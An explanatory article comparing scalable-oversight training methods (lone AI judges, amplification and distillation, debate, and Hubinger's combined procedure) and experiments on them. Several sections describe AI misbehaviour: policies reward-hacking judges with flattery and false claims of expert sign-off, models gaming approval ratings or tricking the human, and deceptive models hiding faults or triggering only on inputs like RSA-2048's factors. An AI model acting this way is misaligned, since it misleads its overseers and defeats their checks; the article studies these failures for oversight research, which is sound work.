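# Comparing debate-based and simpler training procedures for scalable oversight

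## Background: supervising answers that people cannot check

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system on tasks that its supervisor cannot reliably judge unaided. The term also covers the methods proposed for solving it. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the goal as supervision, in the form of labels, rewards or critiques, that stays reliable after models reach human-level performance.

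In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, produces an answer. The answer receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make highly rewarded answers more likely. Rewards are easy to supply when a computer can check the answer against a known solution, as in mathematics problems with a single final answer. This is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). Much other work needs a judge, either a person or another model, and the reward then depends entirely on the judge's verdict. If the judge cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, training will reward convincing answers whether or not they are correct.

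*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) ranks tasks by what the human supervisor is able to do. Suppose the task is to find security flaws in a program. If the program is twenty lines long, a person can find the flaws and the model can copy the demonstration. If it is a forty-thousand-line program that handles a hospital's patient records, the person may fail to find a flaw that lets outsiders read them but still recognise one. When the model claims that a flaw exists and supplies an attack, running the attack shows whether the claim is true. There is no such test when the model answers that the program has no flaw. That answer may be wrong in a way too subtle for the person to notice, so somebody has to point the error out. The person may then be unable to tell whether the alleged error is real, since objections can be flawed too, as can the replies to them.

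Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe tasks whose results people cannot directly check as "beyond human scale" and give managing the security of a large computer network as an example. Waiting to see whether anyone breaks in would eventually show how well a model had done, but far too slowly to train it. Christiano et al. warn that developers tend to fall back on a measurable substitute, such as user satisfaction, and that a model that pursues it hard enough may learn to make things look fine when they are not.

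### A lone judge, and how a policy exploits it

The simplest way to supervise answers that people cannot check is to have a model judge them. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) bases the reward on a model's judgment of the answer. In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), the policy writes two responses to a prompt, and a model picks the one that better fits a principle from a short written list. A preference model learns from many such choices to score any response, and that score becomes the reward. Bai and colleagues used AI choices to make an assistant less harmful and kept human labels for helpfulness.

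A judge can also assess one answer at a time, without a preference model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, sample the judge's verdict eight times and use the share of favourable verdicts as the reward, so six favourable verdicts give 0.75. Their judge is frozen, meaning training never updates it. For the hospital program, the procedure takes the question and the policy's written security review, and trains the policy on the judge's verdicts on that review. This produces a model whose reviews the judge tends to accept.

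The judge may read more than the answer itself. In consultancy, for example, one model argues for an answer and nobody argues against it. Some experimenters assign the answer, so the consultant may have to defend one it would not have chosen. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, prefer open consultancy, where the model chooses the answer, because requiring it to defend wrong answers makes consultancy look worse than it is.

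All of these arrangements are open to reward hacking, in which the policy gains reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal without doing the task better. When the errors are the judge's, this is called judge hacking. It requires no intention to cheat, because the algorithm reinforces whatever scored well. If the judge overrates one style of answer, the policy learns to use that style more often. Kenton and colleagues list flattery, bragging and misleading the user among the behaviours that judges wrongly reward.

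A hypothetical example shows this effect. Suppose the policy reviews 100 programs, some flawed and some sound, and reaches the right conclusion on 60. The judge accepts 90% of the right reviews and 20% of the wrong ones, so the average reward is 0.62 and the judge's verdict is correct on 86 reviews. During training, the policy starts producing reviews that list every function with a tick beside it and claim that a senior engineer has confirmed the result. These reviews are right on only 50 programs, but the judge accepts 95% of them whether they are right or wrong. The average reward rises to 0.95. The judge has not changed, but its verdict is now correct on only 50 of the 100 reviews, which is no better than chance.

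In the example, policy accuracy, which is how often the trained model's own answer is right, fell from 60% to 50%. Judge accuracy, which is how often the judge's verdict is right, fell from 86% to 50%. The two do not always move together. If the policy is wrong about every program and the judge rejects every review, policy accuracy is zero and judge accuracy is 100%. An inaccurate judge does not always ruin the policy either. If the judge errs on 30% of reviews purely at random, right reviews still receive an average reward of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.3, so training continues to favour right reviews, but with more noise. The damage comes from errors that the policy can learn to provoke. Elasky and colleagues point out that the direction of the error also matters, because accepting a wrong answer teaches the policy that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds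 a reward.

A judge's accuracy depends on the set of answers being judged, and training changes those answers. An experiment can therefore show that some form of help makes a judge more accurate on a fixed set of answers without showing whether a policy trained on the judge's verdicts would improve. When Kenton and colleagues trained a policy with a lone judge on mathematics problems, the reward rose while the policy's accuracy fell. A developer without the correct answers would have seen only the rising reward and would not have known when to stop training.

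### Amplification and distillation

Another approach is to make the supervisor more capable. In amplification, the supervisor puts sub-questions to copies of the model and combines the replies. Someone examining the hospital program might ask one copy which functions accept data from outside, then ask other copies, function by function, whether the code checks that data before using it, so nobody has to read all forty thousand lines. The person gets an answer they could not have reached alone, along with a record of the sub-questions behind it. Amplification does not train a model on its own, and it is slow because every question takes several model calls and some of the person's time.

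Distillation speeds this up by training one model to give the slower process's answers directly. Christiano and colleagues collect questions and their amplified answers, and train the model to predict the answer from the question. The trained model takes in the hospital program and returns a conclusion without asking any sub-questions. It can then serve as the helper in another round of amplification, which should produce somewhat better answers for the model to learn from in the next round of training.

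Repeating the process lets the method handle harder questions. If the person always asks five sub-questions, and each of those would in turn take five more, a tree of questions three layers deep has 125 at the bottom. After enough rounds, the model approximates the answer from the whole tree, though it may compute that answer in an entirely different way, because it is trained only on the answers and not on the decomposition. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, calls this imitative amplification. With unlimited data, model size and training time, it would converge to HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), an imaginary tree of people who can all pass sub-questions to further people.

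All of this assumes that someone can split the hard question into easier ones. Sub-questions that each cover a single function could fail to reveal a flaw that appears only when two distant parts of the program interact. A model trained to imitate the amplified answers also learns any mistakes they contain.

Amplification and distillation can be used separately. Distillation can also train a model to copy the majority answer among many samples, and an amplified supervisor can judge answers and assign rewards instead of writing answers to imitate. A comparison that attributes a benefit to "amplification" therefore has to specify which of these procedures it used.

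### Debate

In a debate, two models argue before a judge and get a reward for winning. Under the rules of Irving and colleagues, both models see the question and state an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so one model's gain is the other's loss.

Suppose the first model answers that the hospital program is safe. The second objects that a particular function copies a patient's name into memory without checking its length. The first replies that the only code that calls this function has already shortened the name. The second names another caller that does not shorten it. The judge now has only that call to look up. The judge's verdict is the training signal, and training on it should teach the model to open with answers it can defend. In use, the developer can take the model's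 opening answer without running the debate.

Debate depends on the claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say this has to be tested in any given setting, but they also give theoretical reasons to think that perfect players could help a limited judge decide questions well beyond what the judge could check alone. Beth Barnes, who had studied debates between people while at OpenAI, told the interviewer Daniel Filan in 2021 that a single debate is weak evidence, because the winning answer deserves trust only if the losing side played competently and raised the relevant criticisms. This is why debate needs training over many rounds. Filan raised the concern that models would learn convincing but invalid arguments. Barnes agreed that this was a problem but thought better rules could fix much of it, for instance by letting a debater question an earlier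 copy of the opponent that has not seen where the argument went.

Debate and amplification both break a large question into pieces that a person can examine. Amplification answers many of the pieces and combines the results, while a debate follows a single line of dispute. Christiano and colleagues point out that the incentives also differ, because in amplification an independent copy of the model answers each sub-question, whereas a debater answers it while defending a position on the main question. The debater therefore has a reason to look for errors in the other side's case, but also to hide errors in its own.

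Recent experiments often have one model, the generator, propose an answer and the other, the critic, assess or attack it. Kenton and colleagues reward the critic with the share of the judge's votes that the generator does not win, so if the generator receives 0.75, the critic receives 0.25. In the setup of Elasky and colleagues, the critic may agree with the answer, and then both models can win. Other papers use "multi-agent debate" to mean that several models exchange answers and then vote. This procedure has no judge, so "discussion with voting" is a better name for it. A 2020 proposal, the combined procedure, brings together most of the methods above by training one model both to imitate an amplified human and to win debates between amplified copies.

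### Testing with a weaker supervisor and hidden answers

To test whether any of these procedures works, an experimenter has to know which answers were right, and in the cases that matter most nobody does. Ajeya Cotra proposed a workaround called sandwiching in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). The experimenter picks a task where the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people, and the less capable group tries to get the model to perform as the more capable group would want. For example, non-clinicians might try to train a language model to give sound medical advice without consulting doctors or medical literature. Doctors would then assess the result. In the discussion under her essay, Cotra endorsed a strict version in which neither the experts nor any data from them is used in training.

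Bowman et al. loosened the design by choosing questions with recorded answers, which they could use in place of experts. To make their participants weak enough, they gave them five minutes for questions about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. The studies by Kenton et al. and Elasky et al. replace the less capable people with a less capable model. In Kenton et al., Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model judges a policy of the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash class, much as a developer might use last year's model to help train this year's.

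For the hospital program, the equivalent would be to plant a flaw, hide its location from the judge and the policy, and consult the record of the flaw only when scoring the reviews. Kenton and colleagues withhold their known answers from debate and lone-judge training because a developer who had such answers would train on them directly and would not need a judge. Using the answers in the reward would also make it impossible to tell whether an improvement came from the oversight procedure or from the answers. Kenton and colleagues do use them as the reward in one separate run, with RLVR, which gives a rough upper bound on what the same policy could learn from correct rewards. The bound applies only to final answers, since a policy can reach the right number by bad reasoning.

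A weak model is an imperfect substitute for a person supervising a far more capable system. Kenton and colleagues concede that their judge and policy have similar designs and training data, and that a wider gap between the two might produce different failures. They also expect that distinguishing sound reasoning from persuasion will be harder on questions of value or taste than in mathematics. Irving and colleagues had proposed creating the gap by giving the debaters information that the judge cannot see. But Elasky and colleagues observe that the judge may then benefit because the debaters quote the missing evidence, which shows little about whether debate helps a judge check an answer it can already see in full.

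### What an opponent might add

Replacing a lone judge with a debate about the hospital program changes several things at once. The procedure uses more computation because it adds a model call to examine the code. The judge gets a specific objection to check, and the argument may narrow forty thousand lines to a single function. The objector also gets a higher reward when the answer fails. Only this incentive requires an opponent. Voting over independent samples also uses more computation, a single critique can supply the objection even if its writer gains nothing by winning, and amplification breaks the question into parts.

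If debate improves on a lone judge, the improvement may come from the contest between debaters, or from extra computation, an extra check or a division of the task. The case for an opponent depends on whether debate still does better when simpler procedures get the same resources. A critic that trains alongside the policy might keep finding new errors as the policy changes, while a fixed check would become less effective. But the critic might also learn to fool the judge. Theory can clarify which benefits need an opponent, but only experiments with matched resources can settle the question.

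## The combined procedure: debate, amplification and distillation in one training loop

Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the combined procedure in February 2020 in *Synthesizing amplification and debate*. Researchers had already discussed adding a reinforcement learning reward to amplification, so that the model would not learn only by copying answers. Hubinger was sceptical of such additions, but thought a reward taken from debate might address some of his concerns.

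### The model, the human and the amplified model

M is the model in training and H is a human. Each takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. The amplified model, Amp(M), is H answering with M's help. When the reviewer of the hospital program answers a question by asking M sub-questions and then writing a conclusion, that conclusion is Amp(M)'s answer. M's own answer is what it writes when it answers the same question alone.

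H consults a target copy of M, which the developer updates regularly to match the latest version. Between updates the copy stays the same, so M has a stable set of answers to imitate.

Training needs far too many calls to Amp(M) for the human, H, to take part in all of them, so a random rule selects the calls that involve H. In his overview of 11 proposals, Hubinger suggests letting M answer alone more often when it is confident. His earlier *A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA* (2019) describes one way to choose (IDA is iterated distillation and amplification). A question is split into two sub-questions, and a second model predicts how well M will answer each. The one M seems more likely to get wrong goes to the human, and M answers the other. Hubinger calls the second model an adversary, but it does not debate. A commenter pointed out that both sub-questions might need the human, or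 neither, and suggested a separate weighted coin flip for each.

### One training step

A single step of the combined procedure runs as follows:

1. Draw a question from the training set.
2. Ask Amp(M) for the next argument, given the debate so far. The argument includes the answer that the debater favours.
3. Add the argument to the transcript with a trace of how Amp(M) produced it. The trace is detailed enough for a later debater to examine the computation with transparency tools, which are methods for studying a model's internal workings.
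4. Ask Amp(M) whether the argument is a sufficient answer to the question. If it is not, go back to step 2.
5. Ask Amp(M) whether the even-numbered arguments were more helpful than the odd-numbered ones. Numbering starts at 0, so the opening argument is even.
6. Update M.

Amp(M) writes the arguments, decides when to stop and picks the winner. Kenton and colleagues used a frozen judge, but this judge changes whenever the target copy of M does, and it could get worse as well as better.

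The update combines a debate reward, an imitation distance and a catastrophe penalty. The side that Amp(M) picked gets the higher debate reward. H may have written the arguments, so it is not obvious what M should be rewarded for. In the overview, Hubinger treats M's replies to H as its actions and rewards them based on H's result in the debate. If H won by relying on something M said, training makes such replies more likely.

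The imitation distance measures how far M's answer to a prompt is from Amp(M)'s. Reducing this distance is the distillation part of the procedure. The catastrophe penalty grows with Amp(M)'s estimate of the chance that M will behave unacceptably in use.

Let α, between 0 and 1, be the weight on imitation, and let λ set the strength of the penalty. One way to write the loss for a single argument is:

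loss = α × distance − (1 − α) × reward + λ × penalty

Training lowers the loss, so it favours a small distance, a high reward and a small penalty.

Suppose the question is whether an outsider can read patient records through the hospital program. For argument 0, H asks M which parts of the program accept outside data. M lists three web pages and confirms that each checks for a login, so H concludes that outsiders cannot read the records. Amp(M) judges this insufficient because it ignores every route except the web pages. For argument 1, H asks about other routes, and M finds a nightly backup that the program saves in a public folder. H concludes that outsiders can read the records there. Amp(M) judges this sufficient, ends the debate and picks the odd side.

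Suppose the winner's reward is +1 and the loser's is −1, M's own answers lie at a distance of 0.6 from argument 0 and 0.2 from argument 1, and the penalty is 0.01 for each. With α = 0.5 and λ = 1, the loss is 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.81 for argument 0 and 0.1 − 0.5 + 0.01 = −0.39 for argument 1. The reward makes M less likely to repeat its incomplete list of entry points and more likely to mention the backup, but imitation moves M towards both arguments, including the one that lost.

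This step called Amp(M) five times: twice for arguments, twice to decide whether to stop and once for the verdict. A debate of n arguments takes 2n + 1 calls, and each may involve several sub-questions. Plain amplification needs one call per question.

### Combining the terms

Hubinger lists three ways to combine the reward with imitation. The formula above uses a relative weighting, so a large enough gain in debate can make up for poor imitation. A developer could instead use constrained policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method that maximises a reward while keeping another quantity within a limit. If the limit were an average distance of 0.3 from Amp(M)'s answers, M in the example would exceed it at 0.4 and would have to move closer to them.

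The remaining option is to subtract the distance from the reward. In the example, argument 1 would then get 0.8 and argument 0 would get −1.6. These rewards no longer add up to zero, but the theoretical case for debate depends on a zero-sum game. The weighted loss has the same problem, because it also trains M on more than who won.

The penalty comes from another of Hubinger's posts, *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). In ordinary adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs that make the model behave unacceptably, and the developer penalises the model for that behaviour. But some inputs are impossible to produce during training. For example, a deceptive model might misbehave only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had factored. The relaxed method, which Hubinger took from Paul Christiano, lets the adversary describe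 a situation without constructing it. Amp(M) then estimates how likely the situation is to arise and how likely M is to behave unacceptably if it does. If these probabilities are 1% and 20%, the estimated risk is 0.2%.

An honest mistake counts as acceptable, so a wrong review of the hospital program would not add to the penalty, but deceiving the reviewer could. Hubinger acknowledges that because Amp(M) relies on M, a badly behaved M may also make the check on its behaviour unreliable.

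### From pure amplification to pure debate

The developer can adjust the mix of amplification and debate by annealing one of the terms, or gradually reducing its influence to zero. If the debate reward fades out, M eventually learns only to imitate Amp(M), and in theory approaches HCH, the imaginary tree of people consulting people. If imitation fades out, M approaches whatever strategy wins debates. In the overview, Hubinger expects developers will usually want to fade out the debate reward, because HCH is easier to understand than the end point of reinforcement learning.

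The stopping rule also changes the balance between imitation and debate. If Amp(M) always accepts the opening argument, M has no opponent to beat and only learns to imitate. As debates get longer, the procedure comes closer to ordinary debate. Hubinger likes this rule because it adapts to the question, ending the debate at once if amplification gives a good answer and continuing it otherwise.

The two settings are not interchangeable, because a long debate does not remove the imitation term. With α = 1, M would learn to copy entire debates but get no reward for winning them. To measure what the contest adds, an experimenter should vary the reward and keep debate length fixed. Otherwise, an improvement might come from the longer transcript.

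The stopping rule can also fail where debate is most needed. If the opening argument is wrong but looks complete, Amp(M) accepts it before anyone can object. In the example, a reviewer who thought only of web pages would have stopped at argument 0, and M would have learned to call the program safe. A commenter noted that a debate might also never end, because a weak M may never produce an argument that satisfies Amp(M). A maximum length would fix that but would not prevent stopping too early. Requiring at least two arguments on a random sample of questions would show how often early stopping hides an error.

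### The claimed benefits

Hubinger claims several benefits for the procedure, and each needs its own test.

The debate reward is supposed to guide learning beyond what imitation can teach. A commenter suggested, and Hubinger agreed, that if M cannot imitate perfectly, it will make errors, and the imitation loss does not necessarily steer it towards the least harmful ones. For example, a crude distance measure would treat "the program is safe" and "the program is not safe" as almost the same answer because they differ by one word, but a judge would not. In the overview, Hubinger adds that imitation could supplement the reward, because wins and losses alone give M little information to learn from. But if the reward later fades out, its benefit will last only if winning debates is closely related to imitating HCH well.

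An experimenter could test this claim by training two copies of the same model on the same amplified answers, one with the debate reward and one without, and comparing their policy accuracy. Training a third copy with a different reward would show whether the reward has to come from debate.

Hubinger also expects debaters to produce arguments that people would not have thought of. Imitation works against this because it trains M towards what H already says with M's help. A new idea can enter only if M includes it in a reply and H decides to use it. In the overview, Hubinger makes a similar claim for amplification that rewards human approval. That procedure has no opponent, so the prospect of new ideas is not in itself a reason to prefer debate. He also warns that a model seeking approval may offer ideas that sound good but are useless. A test should therefore count only valid arguments, such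 as those that identify real flaws in the hospital program that H misses when working with an untrained M.

Opponents are also expected to inspect each other. Because the transcript includes a trace of how each argument was produced, a debater could use transparency tools to find deception in its opponent and win by showing it to the judge. Hubinger concedes that teaching this would be difficult. Debaters would have to learn how to inspect a model, that doing so wins debates, and what bad behaviour looks like. To show them examples of deception, the developer would seem to need deceptive models, which it wants to avoid creating. One could test the idea on a small scale by training a model with a known hidden fault, then comparing a debater that is rewarded for finding the fault with an inspector that has the same tools but no such reward.

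For the procedure to return to plain amplification where that suffices, Amp(M) must recognise when an answer is sufficient. Experimenters can easily check this on questions whose answers they know but withhold. If 80 of 100 debates stop after the opening argument and 20 of those 80 arguments are wrong, then in a quarter of the early stops Amp(M) accepted a wrong argument before the opposing debater could respond.

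Hubinger thought the combined procedure was about as likely as plain amplification to be outer aligned, meaning that a model that perfectly met the training objective would behave as people want. He thought it "still quite questionable" whether the procedure would be inner aligned, meaning that training would produce a model that actually pursues the objective.

### When a human makes the moves

The theoretical case for debate concerns the game's equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. If self-play reaches the equilibrium and honesty wins there, how training got there hardly matters. A commenter objected that nothing in the combined procedure makes M reach the equilibrium. Hubinger replied that the reward is the usual zero-sum one and that training still uses self-play. The commenter then pointed out that the arguments are partly produced by humans,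 who do not behave as if they were playing a zero-sum game.

The commenter illustrated this with rock-paper-scissors. At equilibrium, a player chooses each move a third of the time. Suppose M only recommends moves and H makes them, but H dislikes paper and plays rock a third of the time when M recommends paper. If M recommends each move equally often, H plays rock 44% of the time, paper 22% and scissors 33%. An opponent who always plays paper would win 44% of the games and lose 33%.

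M can correct for the bias. Its best advice is paper 50% of the time, scissors 33% and rock 17%. H turns a third of the paper recommendations into rock, which lowers paper to 33% and raises rock to 33%, so H plays each move equally often.

This would cause trouble if the developer later used M without H, as distillation is meant to allow. M would play paper half the time, and an opponent who always chose scissors would win 50% of the games and lose only 17%. Something similar could happen in program reviews. If H ignores a third of the warnings about memory errors, M may learn to exaggerate them and would continue to do so without H.

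Imitation does not fix this. When H plays each move equally often, imitation trains M to recommend each move equally often, and H then plays paper only 22% of the time. If M copies that new distribution, H plays paper 15% of the time. Under pure imitation, the percentage keeps falling until M never recommends paper, and H plays rock two thirds of the time and scissors one third. The debate reward and the imitation loss therefore train M toward different recommendations.

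Hubinger was not very worried, because he mostly wanted the process to end in amplification. He also expected that in most cases M and Amp(M) would become nearly the same in the limit, so annealing towards debate would recover the debate equilibrium. That does not work with this player, because M and Amp(M) match exactly only when M never recommends paper, and an opponent can easily beat that strategy. Hubinger accepted the commenter's defence that if people trust H enough to use amplification at all, Amp(M) should be more capable than M. This may be true on average, but H could still be biased on some kinds of question, and M would learn distorted advice on those questions.

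### Whether the debaters take opposing sides

Another commenter doubted that the reward would teach M to debate. If there is a right answer that the judge might accept, M does best to give it on both odd and even turns. Successive copies of M would then use the transcript as a shared memory to work towards one answer. Hubinger answered the objection about equilibrium but not this one.

The reward gives the second speaker some incentive to disagree, since repeating the opening answer wins only if the repetition seems more helpful. But this incentive is weakest when the judge is easiest to fool. Suppose the opening argument is wrong but persuasive, and Amp(M) picks a clearer restatement of it half the time. If a correct objection is hard for H to follow and wins only 30% of the time, training favours restating the error. If H could follow the objection and it won 80% of the time, training would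 favour objecting.

An experimenter can measure how often the two sides give different answers. Assigning them different answers would guarantee opposition, but it could also force a debater to make arguments it does not believe. Hubinger considers this case in the overview, where a debater has to defend the second most likely answer. It is then unclear what rule could exclude dangerous deception while still allowing the debate.

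### Experiments on parts of the loop

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a run of the full procedure, and the experiments found so far cover only parts of it. Kenton and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train debaters against a model judge, but the debaters have no human help and do not learn to imitate amplified answers.

A plan at Anthropic would have come closer to Hubinger's procedure by having the judge change during training. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a series of experiments on multiple-choice questions about long passages. The researchers intended to start with untrained debates, then strengthen the debaters with reinforcement learning, and finally train the debaters and the judge in parallel. Hubinger's debaters learn from amplified answers as well as from winning, but none of the planned steps included training on amplified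 answers.

Evidence about the procedure therefore has to come from studies of its parts. These studies can show whether a debate reward or an amplified answer helps on its own, but not whether the two would work against each other when they train the same model, as they do in rock-paper-scissors.

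## Amplification and distillation without an opponent

If the developer removes the debate from the combined procedure, the model M can still learn from Amp(M), the human H working with M's help. M can imitate Amp(M)'s answers or seek its approval. The developer can also combine imitation with a reward from a task other than debate. No player in these designs gains when another fails, so comparing them with debate shows what an opponent adds.

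### Imitating the amplified human

Imitative amplification takes a lot of the human's time because H has to repeatedly split questions and combine M's replies. Christiano and colleagues saved most of that time by training another model, H′, to imitate H in this work. Four processes run in parallel. H answers a sample of questions with M's help, H′ learns from H's recorded decisions, H′ answers far more questions with M's help, and M learns from those answers.

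M's replies are random at first, so H can only answer questions that need no help. Once M has learned those answers, H can use them to answer slightly harder questions. The copies of M do not have to work together efficiently. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, M can still learn from them.

Hubinger sees a safety advantage in HCH, the imaginary tree that this process approaches, because it contains only people and the developer can control what they do. He concedes that they might still follow a harmful policy, by accident or on purpose. HCH is also limited to what people can achieve by splitting up questions. If a problem needs an insight that no set of sub-questions can replace, HCH will fail at it, and so will a perfect imitator of HCH.

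A real M would fall short of HCH and might become deceptive during training. As a safeguard, Amp(M) could inspect M every time the developer updates the copy that H consults, but by then M may have learned to hide its deception. The catastrophe penalty in the combined procedure applies throughout training, though M might learn to pass the inspection without becoming safe. Hubinger suggests checking for myopia, which may be easier to verify than honesty. A myopic model picks each answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH, and ignores the answer's later effects. Imitation fits this check well, but a reward that depends on the outcome of a long interaction does not, because it pushes M to plan ahead.

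### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five small algorithmic tasks. In one, M is given a permutation of up to 64 elements, a rule that sends each element to another (or to itself), and must compute where an element ends up after repeated applications. To find its position after 32 applications, H asks where it is after 16, then asks where that element goes after 16 more. H can look up the result of a single application. The other tasks were to evaluate a variable in a chain of assignments, add up a function's values over all inputs matching a pattern, find the distance between two points in a network, and find the root of the tree containing a given point.

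A hand-written algorithm stood in for H. For comparison, the researchers trained a model on the correct answers. Imitative amplification learned all five tasks without seeing those answers and needed at most modestly more training steps than that model. It used about twice as much computation per question, because producing each answer took 3 to 10 calls to both M and H′. M trained on each answer about ten times, which kept the computation from being higher.

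The larger reduction was in supervision, since splitting a question was easier to learn than answering it. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, while amplification called the hand-written algorithm between 6,000 times (for the assignments) and 24,000 times (for the network distances).

These results show that a model can learn from answers it gave while only partly trained, without the process collapsing. They do not show that people can split realistic questions into subquestions, because the experiment used an algorithm that already had a method for splitting its questions. The experiment also did not include debate or voting, so it cannot show whether amplification works better than either.

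### Rewarding the amplified human's approval

In approval-based amplification, H rates M's answer after consulting M about it, and M is trained to earn high ratings. People often find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one, so Hubinger expects that M could learn more efficiently from approval than from a measure of distance between texts. M can also earn approval for an idea H would not have had.

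The end point is then a tree in which people alternate with models, rather than HCH, and each model is trained to please a person who relies on an older model. Hubinger considers it difficult to guarantee that such a tree is safe, because any of those models might be gaming the ratings. The developer will notice bad ideas that fail quickly, but if the failures take years to appear, approval-based training will look better than it is.

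A small change to the rating makes HCH the end point again. H decides on an answer before seeing M's, then rates M's answer by how close it is to H's own. But this no longer rewards M for offering anything H had not thought of, so the developer has to choose between a more predictable end point and new ideas.

In recursive reward modelling, a related design, a separate model learns to predict Amp(M)'s feedback, and M trains against those predictions. Christiano and colleagues expected many practical uses of amplification to learn a reward in this way. Hubinger notes that M could then learn strategies that earn reward over many steps, which approval of single answers would not encourage. But this might also lead the models in the tree to compete for influence over the final result.

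### Adding a reward from another task

The developer can also reward M for how well H does at some task with M's help, while still training M to imitate Amp(M). For example, the developer might plant flaws in practice programs and reward M according to how many H finds. Debate is one of many possible tasks. Hubinger names language modelling and winning human approval as others that might be close enough to imitating HCH to be useful.

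This reward encourages M to present information in a form H can use, which might also make M easier to oversee. However, M gets the same reward whether it informs H or tricks H into the right action.

Hubinger describes a way to reduce this pressure by training two models. The first, an agent, learns the task by reinforcement learning. The second, M, learns to tell H whatever H needs to predict the agent's actions and their results. After training, the developer discards the agent and keeps M. M's objective is pure prediction, so it can stay myopic. But the developer has to pay for training both models, and a deceptive agent could cause harm or interfere with M's training before the developer discards it.

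Some recent training methods have a similar structure. In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one model writes sub-questions as hints, and another learns to produce the resulting solutions without the hints while also training on verifiable rewards. *D-CORE* (2026) describes a model that splits tasks, solves the parts, trains on its own combined solutions and then continues with reinforcement learning. Neither method uses an opponent or relies on a human to split the questions. The hint-based method's verifiable rewards require known answers, so it does not solve the problem of supervising work that nobody can check.

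### Which mistakes an imitator makes

The objection to imitation in the comments on *Synthesizing amplification and debate* was that an imperfect imitator may make the wrong kind of mistake. This can happen even when M imitates as well as it can. Suppose Amp(M) examines 100 programs and correctly judges 60 safe and 40 flawed, but M alone cannot tell them apart. Imitation trains M to match the proportions, so M calls each program safe with 60% probability. On average, it approves 24 flawed programs and raises 24 false alarms.

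If a missed flaw counts for 10 penalty points and a false alarm for 1, M's mistakes add up to 264 points. If M warned about every program, the total would be only 60. A reward based on these penalties would teach M to warn about every program. Training M to imitate Amp(M) discourages this, because Amp(M) gives no warning about 60 of the programs. Amp(M) could supply the reward by rating M's answers, without a debate.

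Training on a reward alone, without imitation, can also fail. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026) describes a system that writes programs from examples of their inputs and outputs. One model proposes intermediate goals, and another tries to write code that reaches them. The first model normally learns both by imitating known correct goals and from a reward based on the second model's success. With both signals, it matched the known goals 75–80% of the time in training. Without imitation, that figure fell to 2–9%, even though the reward kept improving. The resulting system solved fewer than 20% of the new tasks in a single end-to-end run.

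Imitation alone was also not enough, because the second model could not always use the correct goals. This supports combining imitation with a reward, as the combined procedure does, but the reward that helped here came from a cooperating model. The researchers also had correct goals for the model to imitate, whereas Amp(M)'s answers may be wrong.

### How errors grow through the tree

Christiano and colleagues found that M was always less accurate than Amp(M), the system it was imitating. Amp(M) was slightly less accurate than M was on questions one level shallower, because Amp(M) needed several correct replies from M at once.

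The permutation task shows how this adds up. Suppose M introduces its own error 1% of the time at each level. For two applications, H looks up the facts, so M's answer is right 99% of the time. For four applications, H needs two correct replies about two applications, and M then has to learn the combined answer correctly. That makes three steps, and M is right 0.99³, or 97%, of the time. Each further doubling of the number of applications takes twice as many steps plus one. If ε is the error rate per step and d the number of doublings, then:

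accuracy = (1 − ε)^(2^d − 1)

For 32 applications, d is 5 and there are 31 steps, so accuracy falls to 73%. To reach 99%, M would need an error rate of about 0.03% per step. In the 2018 experiments, M could keep reducing its errors because the questions split exactly and had exact answers. On a vague question, such as whether a program is secure, M may have a higher error rate that more training can't remove.

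This calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent and that any error makes the final answer wrong. If M instead got everything wrong on 1% of permutations and everything right on the rest, it would be 99% accurate at every depth.

Shared errors are nevertheless harder to remove than independent ones. If errors were independent, making three attempts at each step and taking a majority vote would reduce the error rate per step from 1% to about 0.03%, bringing the final accuracy back to 99%. But the vote can't correct a mistake that all three attempts make. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expect AI systems' mistakes to be correlated because the systems share weights, training data and training methods.

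Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned about questions whose parts have uncertain answers. Suppose ten papers each give some evidence that a new model is safe, but all rely on the same doubtful assumption. Someone who treats the papers as independent will be far too confident that the model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that neither amplification nor debate has a satisfactory way to combine such evidence, so adding an opponent would not solve the problem by itself.

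H can catch some errors by checking replies against facts. In the network task, the hand-written algorithm asks for the next point on the route, then looks up whether that point is connected to the starting point. If it isn't, the algorithm returns a question mark instead of a distance. This check works even when every copy of M makes the same mistake, but only where H has a reliable fact to look up.

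### Recent tests of splitting tasks

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let a model write code to examine a long text and call other models on parts of it. They varied how many layers of calls it could make. On 20 queries that required comparing pairs of entries, GPT-5 scored 43.9 with no calls to other models, 58.0 with one layer and 76.0 with three. The average cost per query fell from $0.69 to $0.39. On questions about large code repositories, the score rose from 58 to 66 with two layers but returned to 58 with three.

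*Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), an attempt to reproduce this work, reports lower accuracy and much longer running times with deeper recursion. In one case, the calls led the model to list constants from nuclear physics instead of searching the text. In another, the model spent over twelve minutes on a single query and then failed to give its answer in the required form. More layers therefore help only when the question splits well and the model keeps to its part of it. Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model on 1,000 recorded runs, but it learned to make better calls rather than to answer without them, so this did not test distillation.

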